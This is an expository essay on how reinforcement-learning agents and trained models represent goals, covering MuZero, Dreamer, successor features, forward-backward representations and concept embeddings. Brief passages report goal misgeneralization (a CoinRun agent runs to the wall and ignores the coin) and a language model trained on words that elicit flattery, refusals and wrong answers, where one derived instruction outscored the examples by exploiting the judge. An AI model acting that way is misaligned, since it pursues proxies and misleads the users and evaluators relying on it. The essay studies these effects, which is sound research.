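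When the agents played as usual, their models predicted a step or so ahead almost exactly, but the error grew with every further step. The researchers tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors about the policies the same agents adopted later. An agent with such a model may not recognize a better policy for the goal it already has.

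He and colleagues then tested how well the model could support planning on its own. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, and in some runs they also replaced the learned policy, which normally guides the search, with equal probabilities for all actions. Without the learned policy, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with the game's true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned policy, planning beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. They concluded that the policy keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict.

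That protection would not help much after a change of goal, because the policy was also trained for the old goal. The mug robot has learned to carry every mug, so its search would keep returning to that action, and its model would have little training data on mugs left on the table.

He and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to methods that add other training signals. They suggest, but did not test, that a signal such as image reconstruction might help a model generalize when data are scarce.

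### Models that redraw the image

Dreamer, another family of agents, uses that signal. Its model has a decoder, a network that redraws the camera image from the hidden state, and training reduces errors in both the redrawn image and the predicted rewards. This encourages the model to record the colour of a mug even if colour has never affected the reward. *TaskSense* (2026) treats this as a weakness, because the model keeps information from the whole image whether or not it matters for control, but keeping that information is partly an advantage for an agent whose goal may change.

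The advantage is smaller for small objects. The hairline crack in the householder's mug covers about a dozen pixels, or 0.02 per cent of a 256 by 256 image. A model can therefore ignore the crack and still redraw the image almost perfectly, while any improvement in how it draws the wallpaper reduces the error across thousands of pixels.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested this with five control tasks in which they had shrunk the important objects. In one task the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, and the ball was a twelfth of its original size. In another the agent balances a pole a twentieth of its original width. They removed the decoder from DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, and trained the hidden state to match a separate encoding of the image. For each pair of numbers, one from a projection k of the hidden state and one from the image encoding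 e, they calculated the correlation C across a batch of examples and minimized

Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α × Σ Cᵢⱼ² (over pairs with i ≠ j).

The first term makes each number in k agree with the corresponding number in e. The second, weighted by α, reduces repeated information across different numbers, which prevents the encoding from collapsing to something trivial.

The new model did much better than DreamerV3 on the five altered tasks. On 20 ordinary control tasks, the two performed about equally, and the new model trained 1.59 times as fast. Training on randomly shifted copies of each image, a popular alternative, worsened results on the altered tasks, presumably because shifting can damage small details. The researchers did not test scenes with moving backgrounds.

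In these tests the reward depended on the small object, and both models learned to predict reward. DreamerV3 still did worse, so a reward that depends on an object doesn't guarantee that the model represents it well. A model would be even less likely to represent the crack in the mug, because no reward would depend on it until someone poured in boiling water.

### Models that predict an encoding

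*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes newer models built on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predict the encoding of the next observation rather than its pixels. This avoids blurry images and the computation needed to generate them. However, the model can reduce its error by leaving unpredictable details out of the encoding, and only the safeguards against collapse counteract this.

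Suppose the householder wants the robot to ring a bell whenever the dice on the games table show a double six. The camera can see the dice, but nobody can predict the next throw. A model that predicts encodings makes smaller errors if its encoding doesn't distinguish one throw from another. A model with a decoder can reduce its reconstruction error by recording the spots, though only slightly, because they cover few pixels.

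Research in 2026 mostly supports dropping the decoder, but only for particular tasks. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) reports that a model without reconstruction matched Dreamer on the game Crafter. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) describes a model trained to keep information about small patches of future images without reconstructing them. This model matched the reconstruction-based model in plain scenes and did significantly better when ordinary video played in the background, though the tests were small and used an older architecture.

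In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), however, removing the decoder made a robot's policy improve less on a set of long tasks. Another 2026 model, LeWorldModel, had planned better without one. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the results differ because planning may benefit from a compact representation, while learning a policy may need richer information about objects. But the two projects also used different models, so the comparison can't confirm this.

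*StarWM* (2026) states that "what counts as relevant depends on the chosen objective." A model that learns to ignore video in the background will work for a robot that has to lay the table. But if the householder asks the robot to note which programmes the children watch, the model will have discarded the information the robot needs.

### The coin at the end of the level

A training reward can also leave it unclear which goal the agent has learned. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran competently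 to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

During training, the coin was always next to the right-hand wall. A model that represented only the wall would have predicted every reward correctly, so the coin's position was redundant under value equivalence. As with green and grue, only cases outside the training data could distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall.

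*CoinRun* (2023) reports results for a similar agent, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. When the coin was in a random place, the agent collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The agent often picked up the coin in passing but did not seek it out, and it may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

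More varied training helped. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found the problem in another game, in which a mouse collects keys and opens chests. In some test levels the mouse could reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys was a sign that it valued keys too much, although the researchers never rewarded it for collecting them.

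These agents choose actions directly instead of planning with a separate model, and their behaviour doesn't show what their networks represent. A network might represent the coin but not use it, which a probe could help establish.

### Whether goals and models are separable

If the training goal shapes what an agent represents, one might doubt that goals and intelligence are independent. The earlier complaint was that keeping an agent open to every goal takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to plan with a complete model at every step. Designers therefore often train a network to produce good actions or values directly. This is faster, but it ties the network to one reward, and training the whole system on that reward ties it further by discarding information irrelevant to it. An agent with fully interchangeable parts is at the flexible end of a trade-off between flexibility and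 efficiency, and there is no reason to expect most capable systems to be there.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that goals determine what counts as a state. They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the agent ranks equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek word for an end. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there belong to one state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her favourite café form one state and the other routes form another. The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the 7th century, who argued that people group different objects as cups because all of them can help quench thirst.

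Like value equivalence, this theory merges whatever makes no difference to the goal. But it keeps a separate world model. Amir and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and they leave aside how the agent learned it. The woman can regroup her routes as soon as she wants coffee because she already knows where the café is. An agent trained like MuZero and rewarded only for reaching the park might never have recorded the café.

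Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, makes a philosophical version of the objection about people, arguing that how a person divides up possibilities is part of what they value. In the paper's example, Masha grew up keeping Jewish dietary law and later became an atheist. She no longer believes the law matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different meal. The ways people divide up possibilities also come from culture and past experience, so they contain information about values that a person's current explicit values don't. On this view, Masha is ambivalent, and she could reasonably resolve the conflict by changing either her explicit values or her way of dividing up meals.

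Aronowitz exempts ideal agents, and also artificial agents whose designers derive the division from the reward, such as one built to escape hedge mazes. For such an agent, the best representation c is the one with the highest U(π_c) − C(c), so the division only reflects the reward. Here U(π_c) is the expected utility of the plan the agent makes with c, and C(c) is the penalty for using c.

A newly trained MuZero is close to that case. After its goal changes, the mug robot is closer to Masha, because its encoder still divides the world according to a reward that no longer applies. But Aronowitz lets Masha change either side because an inherited division may reflect concerns worth keeping. That reason doesn't apply to the robot, which fails to distinguish red from blue only because its old reward didn't require it. Its makers therefore have good reason to change the model and no reason to change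 the goal back.

### One agent for each goal

These arguments show that a particular agent may be unable to exchange one goal for another. The orthogonality thesis allows for such agents, as it does for AIXI-tl, because it requires only that some possible agent pursue each goal. The robot that never learned colour can't pursue the red-and-blue goal well, but a robot trained from the start with that reward could, using the same networks, training formula and search. In a small example of this, Schrittwieser and colleagues used the same method, MuZero, for 60 games, each with its own reward, and it outscored the previous best program in 42 of the 57 Atari games. All of those rewards were game scores or results, so this is limited evidence about goals in general.

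The strong form is harder to defend because it adds that pursuing a goal for its own sake is no more difficult than pursuing it for pay. Suppose someone trains two robots only to predict reward, value and policy. One robot wants money and earns it every day from many different jobs, so its value predictions depend on colours, prices and people's habits. The other wants only to find a rare stamp, and its reward arrives perhaps once in ten years. If Yudkowsky's aliens offered money for the stamp, the first robot would probably be much better at finding it than the second.

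The second robot has a worse model because it was trained only on reward. Prices and people's habits also affect its chances of getting the stamp, so an accurate value function has to account for them, but the robot learns about them far too slowly from a reward that comes once in ten years. Its makers could also train the model to predict images and conversations, or train it on the first robot's jobs, and then make the stamp its goal. If that is possible, the strong form of the thesis still holds, because the thesis is about which agents could exist, not which ones a particular training method produces. The makers would still have to pay for the broader training.

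## Agents trained to accept any reward

The makers of the mug robot could avoid retraining it for every new goal by first training it without a reward as it explores the house. The householder would state a reward later. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) defines a zero-shot agent as one that can then act well at once, after only elementary calculations and with no further learning or planning.

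A world model with a planner doesn't meet this definition, because the planner has to search again for each reward. Touati and colleagues point out that an easy but impractical solution is to list every possible reward up to some precision and learn the best policy for each. For a house with 1,000 states and ten possible reward levels for each state, the list would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. Practical methods instead prepare the agent for a family of rewards at once, and what the agent represents determines which rewards the family includes.

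### Successor features

Suppose the robot describes each state s by a few numbers φ(s), called features. The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of those numbers that the agent can expect in the future:

ψ(s₀, a) = average of [φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here the agent takes action a in state s₀ and follows the policy afterwards, and γ is the discount factor.

Let the two features be "the mug is in the cupboard" and "the mug is on the table", with γ = 0.9. If the robot carries a mug from the table now, the mug spends one step on the table and the rest in the cupboard, so ψ = (9, 1). If the robot never moves it, ψ = (0, 10). When a reward is a weighted sum of the features, the total reward is the same weighted sum of ψ. A reward of one point per step in the cupboard has the weights (1, 0), so carrying is worth 9 and waiting 0. If the householder would rather have mugs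 on the table, the robot changes the weights to (0, 1), which makes carrying worth 1 and waiting 10.

The totals depend on how the robot will act later, which depends on the goal. The robot therefore learns ψ for many policies, one for each list of weights z. The policy π_z takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z, the sum of the totals weighted by z. Training draws many random values of z and uses only recorded movements, so it needs no rewards.

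When the householder finally states a reward r, the robot looks for the weights that bring the weighted sum of features as close as possible to r, on average over the states in its training data. This is an ordinary linear regression:

z = (average of φφᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of φr)

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) describes this step as projecting the reward onto the features and applying a policy computed in advance. The policy is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the features and training was perfect. If the reward is not such a sum, the agent uses the best linear approximation of it, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

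### Rewards that the features can't express

Suppose the robot has spent equal time in four states: a red mug in the cupboard, a blue mug in the cupboard, a red mug on the table and a blue mug on the table. In that order, "in the cupboard" is (1, 1, 0, 0) and "on the table" is (0, 0, 1, 1).

The householder now sets the red-and-blue goal from the previous case, in which a red mug in the cupboard earns a point and a blue one loses a point. The reward is (1, −1, 0, 0). Its average product with the first feature is (1 − 1)/4 = 0, and with the second it is also 0. Both weights are therefore zero, so the robot is indifferent between all its actions.

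If the householder cares only about getting the red mug into the cupboard, the reward is (1, 0, 0, 0). Its average product with the first feature is 1/4, and the average square of that feature is 1/2, so the weight is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. The robot acts on the reward (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), which doesn't distinguish the red mug from the blue one. This does no harm while the cupboard has room for every mug, because the robot puts the red one away with the others. If there is room for only one mug, the robot has no reason to choose the red one.

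The makers might try to fix this by adding a feature for colour, (1, −1, 1, −1). The red-and-blue reward then projects to (½, −½, ½, −½). The robot prefers red mugs to blue ones, but it values a red mug as much on the table as in the cupboard, so it still has no reason to carry anything. It needs a fourth feature, (1, −1, −1, 1), which combines colour and place. With that feature, the projection is exactly (1, −1, 0, 0). A probe would find both colour and place in the robot with three features. But the robot's policies use only weighted sums of its features, and no weighted sum of those three gives the reward.

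Four independent features can express any reward over four states. With 1,000 equally visited states and 100 such features, the rewards that project to zero form a 900-dimensional space. If each state's reward is random with mean zero, the projection keeps about a tenth of the reward's squared size.

The policies depend only on which weighted sums the features allow, so different sets of features can produce the same policies. For example, replacing the original two features with "there is a mug", (1, 1, 1, 1), and "cupboard rather than table", (1, 1, −1, −1), would leave the robot with the same abilities and blind spots.

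The makers can check for a blind spot before the robot acts by comparing the stated reward with its projection on a sample of states. The projection loses all of the red-and-blue reward and half the squared size of the reward for red mugs alone. Without this check, the method doesn't distinguish a goal that the robot can't express from having no goal.

### Forward-backward representations

Successor features work only as well as the features someone supplies. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed learning the features together with the policies. They start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The expected discounted total reward is the sum of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′) over all states s′, so M contains all the information about the future needed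 to compute this total for any reward r.

A full table of M would be too large, so they approximate it with two learned lists of d numbers each:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward list F describes where the agent will go from s, the backward list B describes how an agent gets to s′, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data spent in s′. Again there is one policy π_z for each z, and it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the approximation is exact, the argument that π_z is optimal goes as follows:

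1. Given a reward r, set z to the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the training data.
2. Multiplying M by the reward and adding up shows that the true total reward for taking action a in s and then following π_z is F(s, a, z) · z.
3. By definition, π_z picks the action for which this number is highest.
4. So π_z always takes the best action according to its own true totals, and a policy with that property is optimal.

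The result also holds approximately. If the average error in F · B is at most ε for every starting point, the policy falls short of the best one by at most 3ε × r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. With ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 3 per cent of the highest total that any policy could conceivably earn.

Nobody has to choose the features, but they can still express only some rewards. Touati and Ollivier state that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Touati and colleagues add that, with either method, the policies are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

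A small d may still be enough for many goals. In one of Touati and Ollivier's examples, an agent moves around a ring. B is the cosine and sine of a position's angle, and F is the same two numbers for the position after the next step. For a target position g, z is B(g), and F · z is the cosine of the angle between that next position and g, so it is highest for the step that brings the agent closer to g. This means d = 2 is enough to reach any target on the ring, however many positions the ring has.

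On the same ring, an agent can succeed at each of two goals and fail at their combination. Suppose the ring is a clock face and the goal is to stand at either 3 or 9. The vector for this goal is B(3) + B(9), which is zero because the positions are opposite. The agent can reach 3 or 9 when given either one as its only goal, but the zero vector gives it no preference for being at one of them rather than anywhere else.

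Touati and Ollivier's trained agents used more dimensions and went to the nearer of two targets. They also avoided forbidden places when the researchers subtracted those places' vectors from the target's vector. In a maze of four rooms, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal, and agents with more dimensions did better. In a version of Ms. Pac-Man, about 100 dimensions were enough for an agent to navigate the screen from the pixels.

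The researchers expect a small d to blur local details, because the best low-dimensional approximation to M keeps the patterns that last longest as the agent moves around. It can still represent rewards that change smoothly from place to place, but rewards that depend on tiny differences are lost first. A goal that specifies a single microstate of the air would be an extreme case of a reward that depends on tiny differences.

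### How well one representation works in practice

Touati and colleagues tested both methods on 13 simulated control tasks. They tried ten ways of producing the features that successor features rely on. Most gave inconsistent results, although features that reflect how easily the agent moves between states did well. Forward-backward representations were the most reliable and reached 85 per cent of the score of agents trained on each task's reward with the same data.

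Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, show that in a world with S states and A actions, an exact solution requires d to be at least S × A. A house with 1,000 states and ten actions would need 10,000 dimensions, and a world with continuous positions would need infinitely many. They also prove that when d is smaller, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted score. This is compatible with Touati and Ollivier's guarantee, because the loss it permits grows with the size of the reward.

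Zheng and colleagues also found that training can fail to converge. The policies depend on F, and F has to predict where those policies lead, so a change in either one changes what the other should be. In a world with three states and three actions, the representation was still inaccurate after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler variant learns F and B only for the behaviour that produced the training data, then improves on that behaviour once for any reward it is given. It converged almost exactly in the same world.

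The simpler variant scored higher than the original in eight of ten groups of simulated tasks, but in five of those eight the gain was five points or less, about the size of the variation between runs. It may do badly when the best behaviour is several rounds of improvement away from the behaviour in the data.

### A humanoid that takes its goal as a vector

The most ambitious test so far is Meta Motivo, a model from Meta that controls a simulated human body with 24 rigid parts. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, report two weaknesses of plain forward-backward training in this setting. A finite d gives the method little guidance on which policies to favour, and random exploration rarely produces useful data because the body falls over easily. Training therefore tends to produce a few similar policies that do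 badly on the tasks people care about.

Their remedy uses unlabeled recordings of human movement, with no record of which muscles or motors produced the motion. They convert each recording to a vector z by averaging B over its states. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the recorded states from those the policy visits when given the same z. In addition to F · z, the policy earns a reward for states that the discriminator classifies as human. During training, the researchers drew some vectors from the recordings, some from poses the model had already reached and the rest at random, to devote more of the model's capacity to meaningful tasks.

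After training, users can give the model a reward, a pose or a movement to copy. For a reward, z is the average of r(s)B(s) over a sample of states. For a pose, z is B of that pose, and for a movement, z is the average of B over the movement's states. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model was competitive with methods trained for each task and better than the unsupervised and model-based alternatives they tried.

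Meta Motivo accepts any reward defined on what it observes, which is only its own body. A reward for raising the left hand gives a useful vector, but a reward for raising the hand that holds the red mug gives the same vector as one that ignores the mug, because the state includes neither the mug nor its colour. The human recordings also favour some goals over others, so the model is likely to do worse at a movement people never make than at walking. *OMG* (2026), which describes a system for turning speech, audio and recorded motion into humanoid robot movements, notes that Meta Motivo and a similar model, BFM-Zero, work close to the level of executing single movements. Another system must still translate a person's request into something these models can use.

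### Adapting to a reward that the vector misses

If the projection loses much of a reward, the agent can continue learning after it receives the goal. Touati and Ollivier suggest estimating the total reward as

F(s, a, z) · z + q(s, a)

where q is a new network that starts at zero and learns from actual rewards by any standard method. They didn't need this step in their experiments. Zheng and colleagues say that the policies from their variant are an efficient starting point for such training.

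The size of the agent's head start depends on the goal. For the robot with two features and the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), the vector supplies the value of having mugs in the cupboard, and q has to learn only the difference between red and blue. For the reward (1, −1, 0, 0), the vector is zero, and q has to learn the entire task. The earlier exploration then helps only by providing recorded movements.

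Those recordings are still useful. If they show colour, the makers can add features and retrain F and B on the same data, which takes more computation but doesn't require sending the robot round the house again. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes two other families of methods, general world models combined with planning and agents trained on many randomly generated rewards. A world model that predicts colour can handle a reward that depends on colour.

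### What exploring without a goal costs in data

An agent that doesn't know its goal also has to explore more. In a simple case, a robot in a house with 1,000 states can try one action in one state as often as it likes. The action leads to each of the states with some unknown probability.

Suppose first that the robot knows its goal and has a score between 0 and 1 for each possible next state. It only needs the average score that the action leads to. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that

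n = ln(2N/p) / (2ε²)

tries are enough to estimate N such averages to within ε, with a chance of at most p that any of them is further off. For one goal, with ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, this gives about 185 tries.

If the householder chooses the scores after the robot explores, the robot has to be ready for any scores the householder might choose. The worst case is always a goal that gives 1 to some set of next states and 0 to the rest. With 1,000 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets, and setting N to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gives about 34,800 tries.

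| What the robot knows before it explores | Tries per action in each state | Tries for 10,000 combinations of state and action |
|---|---|---|
| Its one goal | 185 | 1.9 million |
| A list of 100 possible goals | 415 | 4.2 million |
| A list of a million possible goals | 875 | 8.8 million |
| Nothing | 34,800 | 348 million |

The large number is only partly due to cautious statistics. If all 1,000 next states are equally likely, a robot that tries the action 185 times sees at most 185 of them. The householder could reward exactly the states the robot didn't see. The robot would estimate the average score as 0, when it is actually more than 0.8.

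This calculation covers a single step, but real tasks involve many. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Chi Jin and colleagues, 2020) shows how to collect a dataset from which an agent can later compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward, and proves a lower bound on the exploration required. That bound grows in proportion to S² × A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, compared with S × A for a single known reward. With 1,000 states, leaving the goal open therefore requires, in theory, about 1,000 times as much exploration, apart from constants and terms that depend on the length of the task. Touati and Ollivier point out that the agent must still compute a policy for each reward after exploring.

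Preparing an agent for a fixed list of goals takes far less data than preparing it for any reward, because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In the table, preparing for a million goals takes less than five times as much data as preparing for one. If a household could list everything it might ever ask for, its agent could do without most of the data needed to accept any reward.

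Designers can also limit goals to certain features of the state. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the reward will depend only on a few features, B can be trained on those features alone, and the agent can then be given any reward over them. In Ms. Pac-Man, they used only the player's position on the screen, so their agent could be given any goal about where to be but no goal about how many dots were left.

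None of these requirements counts against the orthogonality thesis, because an agent that has always wanted red mugs in the cupboard needs only the data for that goal.

### What competence at many goals requires

These methods first build a representation, then use it to become competent at many goals. *General agents contain world models* starts from competence and infers the model that an agent must have. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or either-or combinations of such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would.

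Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that, for n greater than 1, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an even chance, P = 0.5, an agent that never does worse than the best possible one on goals of depth 101 has to have the probability right to within √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. Other values show how the bound behaves:

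| P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must still have an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

The proof extracts the probability from a choice the agent makes. Suppose the cupboard door sticks and opens on a fraction P of pushes. The robot's goal is either to beep first and then have the door open on at most r of the next 100 pushes, or to flash a light first and then have it open on more than r. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it only decides whether to beep or flash. It should flash when r is 0 and beep when r is 100. An ideal robot switches from flashing to beeping when r is near the middle of the likely range of openings, so if it starts to beep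 at r = 70, P is about 0.7. The error for such a robot shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the general formula suggests. A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late, which leaves a wider range of possible values for P.

The proof uses only n either-or goals, so an agent's competence at a small set of suitable tasks is enough to imply the model. In tests of a simplified version of the method, on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. Those failures make the theorem's guarantee useless, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

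### Assumptions and rare events

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, transition probabilities that don't change over time and at least two actions. The agent must see the full state and must not choose actions at random. It must also be possible to get from every state to every other one. A real house doesn't meet this last condition, because once a mug breaks, no sequence of actions leads back to a state where it is unbroken.

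An agent can be competent at long goals and still be ignorant of rare events. If the robot drops a mug on one trip in 1,000, the last row of the table allows an error of 0.0045, more than four times the probability of a drop. An agent could therefore be flawless at depth 101 and have a model in which mugs never fall. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true probability would require a depth of about 200,000, compared with about 200 for an event with a probability of one half.

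The theorem concerns what someone could work out from the agent's choices, and the paper makes no claim about whether the agent uses this information to plan. The paper also proves that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the exact probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, with a failure rate below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between beeping and flashing would always succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is somewhat looser than for deterministic agents. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.4, goals with 100 trials determine a probability of one half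 to within about 0.12.

The other extension covers agents that can't see the full state. Even an agent whose sensors always give the same reading must know the transition probabilities if it is nearly optimal at these goals. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required trials, so it needs knowledge only to choose between the two halves of the goal at the start. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick.

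If the robot without a radon detector were nearly optimal at every goal about the radon in the cellar, it would have to know how often opening the window lowers the level. The theorem doesn't show how it could learn this, and someone might have to supply the numbers. The robot might also achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it had.

The conclusion changes if the goals refer to observations rather than true states. Cifuentes points out that when every state gives the same observation, an agent can be optimal at all goals about observations while knowing nothing about the underlying world. He leaves open which probabilities an agent must know in less extreme cases.

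### Which states the theorem covers

The theorem's requirements depend on the list of states. If the list contains only "mug in the cupboard" and "mug on the table", an agent that is good at all long goals over those two states must have a model of how mugs get from one to the other, but it need not represent colour. If the list also distinguishes red mugs from blue ones, an agent that doesn't represent colour will fail at goals such as putting away the red mug and leaving the blue one, so it no longer counts as general.

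Similarly, an agent that can reach any sequence of room temperatures must model how the heater changes the temperature, but the theorem doesn't require it to model the air's microstates. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent like MuZero, whose value-equivalent model is trained for a single reward.

The list of states can only be so coarse, because the probability of the next state must depend only on the current state and the action. If the red mugs had a slippery glaze and fell more often, "on the table" would no longer determine the chance that a mug reaches the cupboard, and the theorem wouldn't apply to the two-state list. Colour would have to become part of the state, and an agent with long goals about cupboards and tables would need to represent it even if none of its goals mentioned colour.

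## Teaching a trained model a new concept, then a goal about it

Successor features and forward-backward representations prepare an agent for new goals before anyone states them. More often, someone has already trained a large model and later wants it to pursue a goal about something it has no variable for. Retraining from scratch would be too expensive, so engineers add the variable to the trained model. The work required depends on what the model already has. It may need only a name for something it can compute, facts it has never seen, or those facts and then a goal about them.

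### A name for one particular mug

Suppose the householder wants pictures of their odd-looking mug in new settings. A text-to-image model, which draws pictures from written descriptions, can draw mugs in general but has no word for this one. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, a way to add such a word.

A text-to-image model begins by replacing each word of the description with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned for that word. Gal and colleagues added an invented word with its own embedding v, and trained only v. The model's 1.4 billion weights stayed fixed. The training data consisted of three to five photographs of the object. At each step, the program added random noise ε to an encoded photograph, gave the model a neutral sentence such as "a photo of S" (where S is the invented word), and adjusted v to reduce

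‖ε − the noise that the model predicts‖²

This is the same error that the model's original training reduced. The model's prediction depends on the sentence, so training moves v towards the value that best helps the model reconstruct the object. Learning one object took 5,000 steps, or about two hours on two graphics processors.

The invented word then worked in sentences that the training had not included, such as requests for an oil painting of the object. The researchers measured likeness with CLIP, a network that compares images by their content. By this measure, pictures made with the new word resembled the photographs about as closely as the photographs resembled one another. But CLIP is not very sensitive to exact shape, and Gal and colleagues report that pictures made this way often capture an object's general character but miss its precise form. Pictures of the mug with the hairline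 crack would probably show the glaze and the handle but not the crack.

In a test with 1 to 25 photographs of one sculpture, about five worked best. Larger sets moved the embedding away from those of real words, which made the sculpture harder to place in new scenes and barely improved the likeness. Using two or three invented words for one object also made it harder to edit. The model did poorly at putting two learned objects side by side, perhaps because each training photograph showed only one.

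### A new word in a language model

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a language model with about four billion weights. They chose seven simple properties of answers, such as being short or flattering the user. For each property, they had a stronger model write three answers with that property to each of 700 questions. Each question ended with a request for that kind of answer, with an invented word in place of the property's name. Training changed only the invented word's embedding, to make these answers more probable than the model's ordinary ones.

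They then tested the model on 100 other questions and calculated how much of the gap the new word had closed:

(score with the new word − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

The model's ordinary answers averaged 787 words, and the short examples averaged 90. The word for short answers closed 105 per cent of this gap, bringing the model's answers to about 55 words. For comparison, the researchers also put ten examples of a property in the prompt without any training.

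| Property | Gap closed by the new word (%) | Gap closed by ten examples in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105 | Not reported |
| Long answers | 36 | Not reported |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 71 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 13 |
| Flattery | 103 | 30 |
| Refusals | 95 | 67 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 49 |

The clear failure was on long answers, where the new word produced only about 1,040 words and the examples were about 1,500 words long. On the five properties tested both ways, the new word closed about 100 per cent of the gap on average and the examples closed 46 per cent. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed 96 and 86 per cent from the examples alone. A more capable model may therefore need no training for a concept of this kind.

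The new words were less reliable when the request changed. Words trained on a single phrasing closed 75 per cent of the gap across several phrasings, and 52 per cent when a request used two new words at once. Training on 16 phrasings, some of them negated, raised these figures to 96 and 76 per cent, but generally used ten times as many training steps.

The researchers also asked the model what the new words meant. When they asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, the list included "lack". They then asked the unchanged model for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, though no English speaker would guess that meaning. For each word, they also had another model condense Gemma's longer explanations into an ordinary English instruction, and these instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. Evidently the model could already do most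 of what the new words meant, and the training only added a way to refer to it.

A model can score highly without having learned the intended concept. The examples of wrong answers contained factual errors, but the instruction derived from the model's explanations was to produce random strings of characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. That instruction closed 127 per cent of the gap, because the judge rated the resulting answers as even more wrong than the examples.

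A planner pursuing a goal must also recognise whether a predicted outcome has the property, not only produce answers on request. Hewitt and colleagues did not let their model write the new words. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a second list of numbers for each new word, which the model uses when it chooses what to write. It also uses more varied questions about the concept. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) gives examples of a model that learned embeddings for the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs" from pictures. The model could write them in its own sentences and usually chose the singular or plural correctly. The examples come from a few selected prompts, so they show that such use is possible but not how often it succeeds.

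### How much one embedding can store

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, used definitions instead of examples. They replaced the concept's name with a new word throughout a text about the concept. They then froze a language model with eight billion weights and trained only the new word's embedding to make the text as predictable as possible.

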